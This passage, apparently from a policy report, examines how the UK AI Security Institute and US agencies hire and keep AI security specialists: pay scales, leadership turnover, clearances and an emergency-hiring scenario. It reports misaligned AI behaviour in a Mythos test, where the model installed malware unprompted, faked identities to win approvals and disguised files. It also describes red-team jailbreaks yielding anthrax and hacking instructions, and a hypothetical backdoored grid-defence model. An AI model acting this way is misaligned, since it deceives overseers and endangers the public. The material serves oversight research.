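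Security vetting limits whom the institute can hire. For posts that need it, the standard clearance usually requires at least two recent years of residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. These requirements exclude most of the people now working in San Francisco. According to its careers page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But when DSIT recruited team leaders, it refused to sponsor visas and largely limited eligibility to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and settled Europeans. An American with no other citizenship would generally not have qualified, although an American, Xander Davies, leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

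### A salary in two halves

In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at five levels of seniority. Each salary combined the base pay of a civil service grade with a "technical talent allowance". The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* gave the full scale:

| Level | Total package | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as share of package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
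| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | 45%–52% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | 50%–55% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | 47%–51% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | 45%–49% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | 53% |

At Level 7, the allowance made up more than half of a researcher's pay. Levels 6 and 7 had the same base salary, so the entire difference in pay came from the allowance. A Level 7 researcher earned more than twice the median for Grades 7 and 6, and about 50% more than the median senior civil servant. Elsewhere in Whitehall, experts usually have to become managers to earn that much. The Institute's research posts also sit outside the government's special pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they require deeper technical knowledge.

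Staff receive the allowance as part of their normal pay, but the government pays pension contributions only on base salary. At 28.97%, the contribution for a Level 7 researcher is about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance were included.

The pay scale has not kept up with prices. In summer 2026 the institute was still offering £125,000 to £135,000 at Level 6, and DSIT expected new entrants to start at the bottom of the band. In July the institute advertised for somebody to lead work on pay, technical allowances and retention, which it described as "top priorities" for its director and chief technology officer. The job paid £44,620 and included helping to design offers for some of the world's most sought-after researchers.

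AI companies pay far more than the institute, where staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. Many of these staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express. That description is loose, because such packages often consist largely of shares and cover several years, but even $2 million over four years would be $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times the institute's maximum.

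The Treasury is unlikely to approve an allowance that closes that gap, so the institute depends on people who will accept less money for other reasons. Relying on them has an advantage if Gailmard and Patty are right about zealots. But such a pay cut is much easier to accept at 25, Davies's age, than with children and a mortgage. Some of these people also call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave.

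### Two leaders, two sets of qualifications

In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal leaders. The Director would lead policy, national security work and operations, and the Chief Research Officer would lead the science. They would share responsibility for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation.

The AI Security Institute required much more technical knowledge of applicants for Chief Research Officer than of applicants for Director. The advertisement for Chief Research Officer listed "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", with a record of original contributions, among its essential criteria. Candidates for Director needed a strong understanding of AI systems and their security risks, or "a demonstrable ability to rapidly acquire and deploy technical expertise". A capable generalist with no background in AI could therefore apply. The Director's salary started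 at £100,000, £45,000 less than the institute offered its top researchers in 2025.

Few people can both lead research in machine learning and win an argument with the Treasury, so dividing the job makes sense. The Vaccine Taskforce similarly divided its leadership between Bingham and a civil servant. But the two leaders may disagree, and both were to advise ministers and the national security community directly. The Chief Research Officer might think a worrying test result is too uncertain to report, while the Director wants to warn the Prime Minister that evening. Neither job advert gives either of them the authority to settle such a disagreement. The American navy avoids this problem by requiring a single director with a technical background.

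The advert also required new Directors to accept a "minimum assignment duration" of three years, but described this as "an expectation only" that was not part of the contract and did not bind either side. By contrast, the head of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term set by law.

In August the government named Henry de Zoete as Director and Nate Burnikell as Chief Strategy Officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a former ministerial adviser who also founded a technology company, knew the subject well but had not made his career in research. He had advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

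Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes a generalist's early career. He joined through the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, and worked on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. He then became Head of Safety in the 2023 taskforce and stayed with the subject, eventually running the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. His career suggests that officials can acquire expertise in a new field if they work in it for several years.

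It is less clear what happened to the job of Chief Research Officer. UKTN did not mention one, and in October the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of Research Director. On 30 November the institute's website named both de Zoete and Burnikell as its Directors. The institute may have appointed a research chief with little publicity. If not, the post for which it required original research was still empty five months after the advert, and the two people at the top were both better known for policy and management.

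### Who moved, and where

De Zoete was the third person to run the institute in about eighteen months. Oliver Ilott was Director in March 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, then took over as interim director, as Transformer first reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had led an AI research laboratory, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*, so he had more technical experience than the advert for the Director's job later required. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

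Ilott rose to director general for emerging technology and AI at DSIT. In August 2026 he took charge of Burnham's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The institute lost an experienced head, but the government kept someone who understands AI testing and gave him a team with much more influence over policy.

Jade Leung's departure from full-time work was probably a greater loss. She had helped establish the institute, and by 2026 she was both its Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She gave up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's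 Hoover Institution. When she left, the government had not yet chosen a new adviser. She had connected the research teams to Downing Street, and her jobs in both places became vacant at the same time.

The institute does not seem to publish a leaving rate that can be compared with the civil service's 8.9%. The nearest substitute is to compare its leadership at two dates. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* listed six leaders in March 2025: Ilott, Leung, Hogarth and three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. By November 2026 at least four of the six had left those posts. The careers page quoted Irving, as a former chief scientist, and Gal, as a former research director, recommending the institute to applicants.

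Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and leaders may leave faster or slower than their staff. Some knowledge also remains available after people leave. Antony Declercq, who led the institute's work on designing bodies to regulate AI security, now works on the same problem at a research organisation, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. The government can still read what he writes, but it can no longer assign him questions to work on.

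### Outside testers and grants

In its first months the taskforce relied heavily on other organisations. In September 2023 it announced partnerships with ARC Evals, which tested whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, and with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users, became a partner in October. The announcements gave no prices. In late 2024 the institute hired Faculty, a British AI consultancy, to survey how people use language models to help commit crimes.

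Contract notices would also show the prices, but not the quality of the evaluations. The institute is better placed to judge quality than most public bodies, and it has technical expertise that the PPE buyers of 2020 lacked. Its team leaders may have to oversee research by outsiders as well as their own teams' work, and over 100 technical colleagues can review the results.

The institute's largest published payments are for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, rather than for testing models. Through the Alignment Project, it has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, or about £450,000 each. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the project's backers at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. Their money allows more research than the institute could fund alone, but it also means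 that companies are helping to pay for a programme run by the body that tests their products. The institute also has a research agreement, which it describes as a partnership, with Google DeepMind.

### What the testing has changed

The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's red team used an automated program to send a chatbot thousands of questions until the chatbot gave instructions for making anthrax. The team recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. It passes such findings to the company concerned, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

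Companies have confirmed that the institute's work changes their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed descriptions of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards after the institute found a general method of getting round them. Both companies had something to gain from looking cooperative, but they were also admitting that a government team had beaten their own defences. Their reports are some of the clearest evidence in these cases that hiring specialists into government made a difference.

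Red-team work also avoids much of the problem with judging people who prevent disasters, because a manager can see within days whether the team broke a safeguard and whether the company's repair held. It still carries the risk that Holmström and Milgrom described. If broken safeguards bring the most credit, researchers may neglect questions with no quick answer, such as whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The institute does study that question.

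The institute's technical reputation has given it unusual access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days later. In a later test, Mythos tried to install malicious software without specific instructions, created false identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

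The institute's influence on ministers is harder to establish. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he cited a letter from the institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that they believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

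Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. The same day he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

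The letter clearly shaped what Burnham told Parliament, but it is unclear whether it changed his decisions. He had already given AI a minister who attends cabinet, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Separating the institute's influence from theirs would require knowing what he had been planning that week. Still, unlike the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus, this warning clearly reached the Prime Minister, and the public could read it.

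Foreign governments have also taken an interest. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, calls the British institute a template for others. Because she was involved, her praise is weaker evidence than Australia's spending on a similar body.

### Company ties and voluntary access

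The institute needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies that build the models have trained many of those people. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Irving at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time he said this its prospective valuation was as high as $900 billion. Selling such a stake is a much stronger safeguard against conflicts of interest than declaring it.

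Future jobs are harder to deal with than past ones. A researcher on a two-year tour of duty may hope to join a company whose model they are testing, much as NISA's officials expected to return to METI. But NISA's officials did well by avoiding trouble, whereas AI companies want to hire people who are good at finding weaknesses, so a red-teamer who breaks a famous model improves their job prospects. The temptation to go easy on a company is probably greater for staff who decide what to publish or how strongly to word advice to ministers, since rival firms are less likely to reward them for upsetting an employer in the same industry. A waiting period before staff could join a company whose models the institute had tested would reduce this temptation but make recruitment harder.

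The institute also differs from NISA in running its own tests, which counts in its favour. NISA largely relied on the utilities' own calculations. But the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, so they can discover that a system gives dangerous answers but cannot check what its developer did to cause or prevent them.

The companies also choose whether to cooperate. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot approve or ban a model. If a company dislikes a finding, it can delay access to the next model or give the testers less time. That could discourage the institute from publishing criticism, although it did publish embarrassing results about Mythos. Companies have reasons to keep cooperating, since a government test catches problems and reassures customers. Those reasons are weakest when a test threatens to delay an important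 release. Even after his warning in November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not require them to accept it.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. With a legal right to test models, the institute would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. But engineers who now discuss weaknesses freely might bring lawyers to meetings once a bad result could block a sale. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is reasonable for a working recipe for anthrax, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the testers are too lenient.

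Exception appointments add a further weakness because they bring in specialists for a fixed period. Someone on a two-year term may spend months of it obtaining clearance and learning how ministers make decisions. But AI is changing so quickly that a researcher fresh from a company may know more about the latest systems than a colleague who left one five years ago. Some turnover among the testers is therefore useful, provided that enough people stay who remember what the institute found in earlier models and what the companies promised to do about it. Not all posts are fixed-term, since a job site listed the 2025 research scientist post as permanent.

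### Fellows paid for by Meta

Elsewhere in government, an AI company has paid for the experts. In January 2026 the government announced that Meta was giving $1 million for AI fellows through the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows work on public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. One of the institute's projects for government involves models that analyse images and video to help councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair first. Ian Murray, the minister responsible for digital government, expected the fellows to help with healthcare, policing and transport.

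Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, said that the company was placing AI experts "at the heart of government institutions". The government gets skilled people it might not otherwise be able to afford, and they can build tools that a department would have had to buy from a contractor. But Meta also develops AI models that a department might use. Even a fellow who doesn't want to favour Meta may turn to its tools first, and officials who brought in the fellow because they lacked expertise would struggle to tell whether another supplier's were better. They could reduce the risk by having somebody with no link to Meta choose the models. The AI Security Institute's allowances cost taxpayers more, but they let the government employ its researchers directly.

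## AI security staff in the United States government

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Britain announced its own. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models from many of the same companies as its British counterpart but has stayed much smaller. In 2026 the White House gave most of the government's new AI security work to other agencies. Some of them had plenty of technical staff, but one had just lost about a third of its workforce.

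### Five ways to hire a specialist

Most civilian federal employees belong to the competitive service. To fill a job there, an agency advertises it, scores the applicants and chooses from those with the highest scores, with a preference for military veterans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, allows a faster process called direct hire for occupations in which it recognizes a shortage or a critical need. The agency still advertises the job but does not have to score or rank applicants.

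The excepted service consists of posts outside those procedures. Its Schedule A covers jobs for which OPM considers ordinary examining impractical, such as chaplains and temporary scientific experts. Agencies can also borrow people from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or appoint temporary experts and consultants under a separate law. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), compares the routes for outsiders in detail.

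| Route | Who can use it | Pay limit, 2025 | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive service | Any qualified citizen | $195,200, including local supplements | Permanent |
| Direct hire | Applicants in shortage occupations | $195,200, including local supplements | Permanent or a fixed term |
| Schedule A (excepted service) | Almost anyone, though one version is only for university teachers | Normally the same federal pay scale | From 30 days, renewable once, to four years |
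| Secondment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable, and the lender can keep paying the normal salary | Two years, renewable once |
| Temporary expert or consultant | Anyone | About $163,000, or unpaid | No limit if the work is occasional, otherwise a year at a time |

Whichever of these routes a person takes, the clearance they need depends on what they will see, so a consultant and a permanent official who read the same classified files need the same one. LawAI puts the usual wait at several months for a Secret clearance, and at six months to more than a year for Top Secret with access to specially protected intelligence. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, but may restrict their work so heavily that there is little point in starting early. Foreign citizens cannot hold a clearance, and they earned 59% of the AI-related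 doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

The federal pay ceiling alone cannot explain why CAISI is so much smaller than Britain's institute. The ceiling is $195,200, almost exactly what the British institute paid its top researchers, including their allowance. Companies, however, can pay leading AI researchers seven or eight figures a year, which is why pay is the better-known obstacle.

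Each route for bringing in outsiders has a drawback. A secondee's home institution may keep paying their normal salary, sometimes with a charitable foundation's money, but companies cannot lend staff. A temporary expert can come from a company, and can keep the company's salary by waiving government pay, but may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. Schedule A is less restrictive about the work but provides no way to share the cost. In practice, all three routes usually take three to six months.

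Agencies can ease the conflict-of-interest rules by designating a short-term employee as a "special government employee", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside salary. They can also use contractors, to whom most of those rules do not apply. But a contractor may not make decisions for the government, and federal guidance requires an agency to have enough capable staff of its own to judge the contractor's work. This makes the intelligent-customer principle an official rule, which an agency with no AI specialists cannot properly follow.

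### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department placed the AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency best known for measurement. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, led its technical work on safety. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name.

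CAISI continued testing models. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, it examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and studies whether hostile actors could use such models to develop chemical or biological weapons. It has also evaluated Chinese models. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, as in Britain.

In 2025 CAISI's staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A small team can evidently do valuable work, though it cannot test every model for every danger.

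CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay about 51 people at the federal salary ceiling, with nothing left for pensions, computing or travel. LawAI counted slightly more than 20 people at CAISI in 2025.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", a phrase some of the British institute's staff also use. In June the committee had unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, that would make CAISI permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because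 nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns had done AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his experience was the closest to CAISI's work. The government asked him to resign in the spring after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration has clashed with Anthropic over the use of the company's models.

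Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked in naval research, and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, the company that manages JASON's contract. Fall resigned in July after three months. An official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head of CAISI as well. The Commerce Department did not say when it would choose a permanent director.

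If the *Post* is right about Burns, his removal is bad for recruitment. An official can sell shares in an AI company, as Hogarth did in Britain, but cannot change where they used to work. Most people who know frontier models well learned about them at one of a handful of companies, any of which could fall out with a later administration. A researcher considering leaving one of them for CAISI now has to weigh that risk as well as the pay cut.

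### The hiring drive and the cuts

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, in what the White House called a talent surge. OPM approved direct hire for several kinds of AI post that December. The White House announced more than 150 hires by April 2024, more than 200 by July and more than 250 by October. These totals included people who support AI projects, such as data and product managers, so they do not show how many recruits could have tested a frontier model. The Department of Homeland Security ran its own rapid hiring drive for an "AI Corps" and, according to LawAI, hired roughly 50 people.

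The new administration froze most hiring in January 2025 and offered employees several months' pay if they agreed to resign. The next month, agencies dismissed thousands of people on probation, the first year or two of a federal job, when employees have few rights of appeal. Many of the AI recruits had joined in the previous year, so they were among the easiest staff to remove. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, later said that about 317,000 people left the government that year and about 68,000 joined.

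It is much less clear how many AI specialists left. Some members of the AI Corps resigned or took the government's offer, and several senior people left the Pentagon's AI office. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian agencies' networks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year by mid-2026, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* That figure covers the whole agency and does not separate departures from moves to other agencies. LawAI's interviewees said the government had no comprehensive list of AI security professionals with security clearances. In 2023, federal auditors found that the Pentagon struggled to identify its AI workforce. Without such records, nobody can work out how many of the people hired in the talent surge remain.

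The administration soon began to recruit technologists again. In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 of them, mostly early in their careers, for terms of around two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The pay is generous for a young engineer in government, and agencies get people who have used recent tools. But Tech Force was not designed to replace the knowledge of people with ten years' experience defending federal networks, and most of its recruits are due to leave around the time they learn how their agency works.

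Non-profits also supply staff. Horizon, which places technical and policy specialists in government, launched a Rapid Response Fellowship in 2026 to fill federal AI security posts quickly. Horizon describes an urgent shortage of staff, a claim that also promotes its programme, but Kratsios told Congress much the same about CAISI.

### Reclassifying policy posts

Agencies must give a reason to dismiss most federal officials other than political appointees, and those officials can appeal. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category without these protections, for career officials whose work influences policy. Biden abolished it in January 2021, before agencies had moved their staff into it. Trump revived it on his first day back in office under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM issued the final rule in February 2026.

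OPM estimated that about 50,000 posts would qualify, or roughly 2% of the workforce. Agencies are still supposed to recruit for these posts on merit, but officials who hold them can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, if they are dismissed. The president has to name the posts in a further order before the rule moves anybody.

Supporters argue that the rule makes officials more accountable to voters. Voters choose the president, the president chooses the heads of agencies, and those heads direct the officials. If an official can delay or weaken a policy with little risk of dismissal, they say, voters have nobody to hold responsible for the result. James Sherk, who developed Schedule F as a White House adviser, also stresses how hard it is to remove poor performers. Federal auditors found in 2015 that dismissing one typically took six months to a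 year, and sometimes longer. Supporters add that the rule forbids patronage and loyalty tests.

Opponents, including the federal unions and the government-management non-profit Partnership for Public Service, reply that agencies can already dismiss officials for misconduct or poor work. They doubt that a ban on loyalty tests gives much protection to an official who cannot appeal outside the agency. They also expect officials to withhold unwelcome advice and experts to choose employers who offer more job security.

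Each side is worried about a real failure, since some officials obstruct elected governments and others keep quiet to protect themselves. In work on rare disasters, silence is probably more dangerous, because a minister or president will usually notice when an official holds up a policy, but nobody notices when an official decides not to write a warning. By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, less job security gives officials less reason to learn a field, though a president may also give more say to officials he can remove, which would encourage them to learn.

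The effect of reclassification on AI security staff depends largely on which posts the government counts as influencing policy. A scientist who only runs tests might fall outside the category, while one who also recommends restrictions on a model could fall inside it. Reclassification would matter most to specialists who had stayed for several years, because new recruits already have few appeal rights during probation. Statistical studies of political appointees mostly measure how well agencies run their programmes, which is only indirect evidence about whether experts give honest warnings.

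### Who received the new work in June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model had such strong hacking abilities that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the heads of the largest banks together on the day of its announcement in April 2026. The White House responded in June with an executive order on AI innovation and security and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Horizon sets out which agencies received which tasks:

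| Agency | Main new tasks | Staff and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software flaws; help to lead a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release | Little AI policy work before Mythos |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models"; help companies to protect their technology | Many cyber specialists and an AI Security Center |
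| CISA | Order civilian agencies to strengthen their defences; help them to obtain AI tools | Experienced, but short of staff and on its third acting director |
| Energy Department | Provide secure computing and an AI test range | National laboratories with weapons scientists and supercomputers |
| OPM | Hire more cybersecurity staff through Tech Force; create a reserve of outside AI experts | Controls hiring rules |
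| NIST, including CAISI | Give advice on a secret test of models' hacking abilities and on the voluntary scheme | CAISI's testing experience and agreements with developers |

The Treasury, NSA and CISA lead the secret test, and the NSA director will use the results in deciding which models to cover. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department. An agency's political influence seems to have mattered at least as much as its experience testing AI, since the Treasury received far more work than CAISI.

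The choice of the NSA is easier to defend. It has more people who understand cyberattacks than any other federal agency, and that expertise is needed to judge whether a model could break into a power company's network. It can also compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence on foreign hackers. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, spent much of his career in special operations and had little cyber experience, but he has a large technical staff to advise him.

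OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. One reason is that outside scientists can check methods that CAISI publishes but not classified tests. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may have reason to exploit a flaw that a model discovers and to delay telling anyone who could fix it. CAISI has no such conflict. Neither agency needs to do all the work, and Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center already cooperates with CAISI on evaluations.

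The White House has kept the coordinating role but has few people to carry it out. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly wrote much of the executive order, has a few dozen staff, and some of those who worked on AI left around the time of the order. The order focuses mainly on hacking because the alarm over Mythos was about hacking. If the next alarming model is good at biology, offices that now have little role will have to take over much of the work.

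### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would also consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Trump's announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces, names three other leaders:

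| Leader | Law | Government | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Over two decades in corporate law; later US Attorney in Manhattan | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, 2017–2020; Director of National Intelligence since August 2026 | Engineering degree; helped to set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice |
| Andrew Ferguson | Solicitor general of Virginia | Counsel to Senate Republicans; chairman of the Federal Trade Commission since 2025 | No technical career |
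| Emil Michael | Law degree | Adviser at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011; its under secretary for research and engineering since 2025 | Business executive at Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Law degree | Director of OPM since 2025 | Venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz |

All four trained as lawyers, and none has worked as an AI researcher. Clayton has an engineering degree from the University of Pennsylvania, according to a profile in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in law, financial regulation and security. Michael and Kupor know the business side of the technology industry. Burns, Fall and Raman had more scientific experience than anyone on this list. Clayton could not meet the technical background and experience requirements that US law sets for the director of Naval Reactors.

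Legal and political skill does suit the force's first assignment. Under its charter, it is to review how agencies learn about AI breaches, hacks and other failures, and to recommend better responses under the agencies' existing powers. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, that report is due on 1 February 2027.

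The members also have some useful powers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Kupor can change hiring rules, and Michael's office, which abandoned JASON in 2019, runs much of the Pentagon's research. But none of the four comes from the Treasury, CISA or the Commerce Department, which are responsible for the clearinghouse, the civilian networks and CAISI respectively. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so it can ask them to settle a dispute between departments. But none of its members could tell from a test result whether the dispute was about a serious danger. The force will depend on its staff for that, and the announcement gave no information about who they would be.

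Clayton has said that the risk of not being first in AI is high. That is a reasonable concern for an intelligence chief, but it gives the force two aims that can conflict: keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans from its possible harms. Japan's METI had similar aims for nuclear power. If test results give reason to delay an American model, the same four people will have to weigh the delay against the lead they are supposed to defend.

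### One engineer and a failing power grid

LawAI's report describes a hypothetical crisis in which the government urgently needs outside specialists. Several regional grid operators share an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. It does well in testing and in its early months of use. The operators then notice small, unexplained changes in power flows while the system reports no problems. They also realise it has stopped flagging a kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign government with a history of making cyberweapons invaded an American ally.

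The operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on. The system may be helping the attackers, but if the operators turn it off, they lose their shared defences when they most need them. The White House sets up a task force, which needs someone who can search a large model for backdoors. Suppose the best candidate is an American engineer at a frontier AI company.

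The task force must first find an AI security expert. Agencies have no common list of experts, and several may approach the same person at once. LawAI wants each agency to record its staff's AI security skills so that officials at least know which skills they lack.

CAISI then needs a legal way to hire her. She can't be seconded because she works for a company, and the secondment scheme isn't open to companies. CAISI could appoint her as a temporary expert, but its own staff already study backdoors, and a reviewer might object that she would be doing their regular work. The most promising route is a part of Schedule A for critical hiring needs, which LawAI thinks could take only days or a couple of weeks. It allows 30 days of employment and one 30-day extension. LawAI proposes creating a new hiring power for AI emergencies, or opening the secondment scheme to companies, with safeguards against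 undue influence.

Federal recruiters may not know enough about AI to judge whether a candidate is good enough, and the task is harder if the candidate lacks an advanced degree, one of the signals they usually rely on. LawAI proposes paying for recruiters who understand AI and have time to get to know likely candidates before an emergency.

Her shares are a harder problem, because even a special government employee commits a crime by working on a matter that would directly affect their own financial interests, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. If her company built the grid's defence system, she is probably the best person to examine it, but she also has the most obvious conflict of interest. LawAI suggests that ethics lawyers settle what they can in advance and keep such people away from decisions that could benefit their employers.

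The security clearance is usually the slowest step in hiring an AI security specialist. Evidence of a foreign attack may include intelligence that the specialist cannot see without a Top Secret clearance, which takes at least six months. An interim clearance might save several months, but some agencies turn down applicants who have used drugs in the past and others do not. A 60-day emergency appointment under Schedule A could end before the clearance arrives. LawAI recommends hiring more investigators, making the rules on past drug use consistent, and having agencies accept one another's clearances.

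If the agency took three to six months to hire her and only then began a Top Secret check of six months to a year, she would be hired and cleared nine to eighteen months after the request. Doing both at once would still take six months to a year. She might then wait a few more weeks for a building pass, a laptop and access to the files, but the grid operators need her within days.

LawAI mainly proposes finishing most of these steps before a crisis. A national AI reserve corps would recruit specialists, clear them and train them with the agencies, perhaps twice a year, while they stayed in their ordinary jobs. If the grid began to fail, an official could telephone the engineer and expect her to start almost immediately. Contracts set up in advance could also reduce some of the delay. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency can place an order under an existing umbrella contract, the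 kind that JASON relies on, in a few weeks to two months. Setting up a new one generally takes several months or more.

The June 2026 memorandum adopts the idea of a reserve and assigns OPM to create it. LawAI had suggested housing it in the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST. OPM can remove obstacles in the hiring rules, but it does not manage emergencies, so another agency would have to run the exercises. Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at AI companies told LawAI's interviewers that they would be less willing to join a programme there because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

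The example probably overstates how long she would have to do nothing. The grid operators own the logs and the defence system, and could hire her firm that afternoon to examine them without any secret intelligence. A reserve would be more useful for connecting her findings with what the intelligence agencies knew.

The expert might still not come when the government calls her. If one company's model has a backdoor, every other company will want its own experts to check its models for one, and her employer may refuse to let her go. LawAI proposes job protection like that of military reservists, which would stop the company from dismissing her for answering the call. It also suggests that the government offer employers public recognition and modest financial support, but neither is likely to persuade a company that thinks its own models may be compromised.

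## The European Union's AI Office

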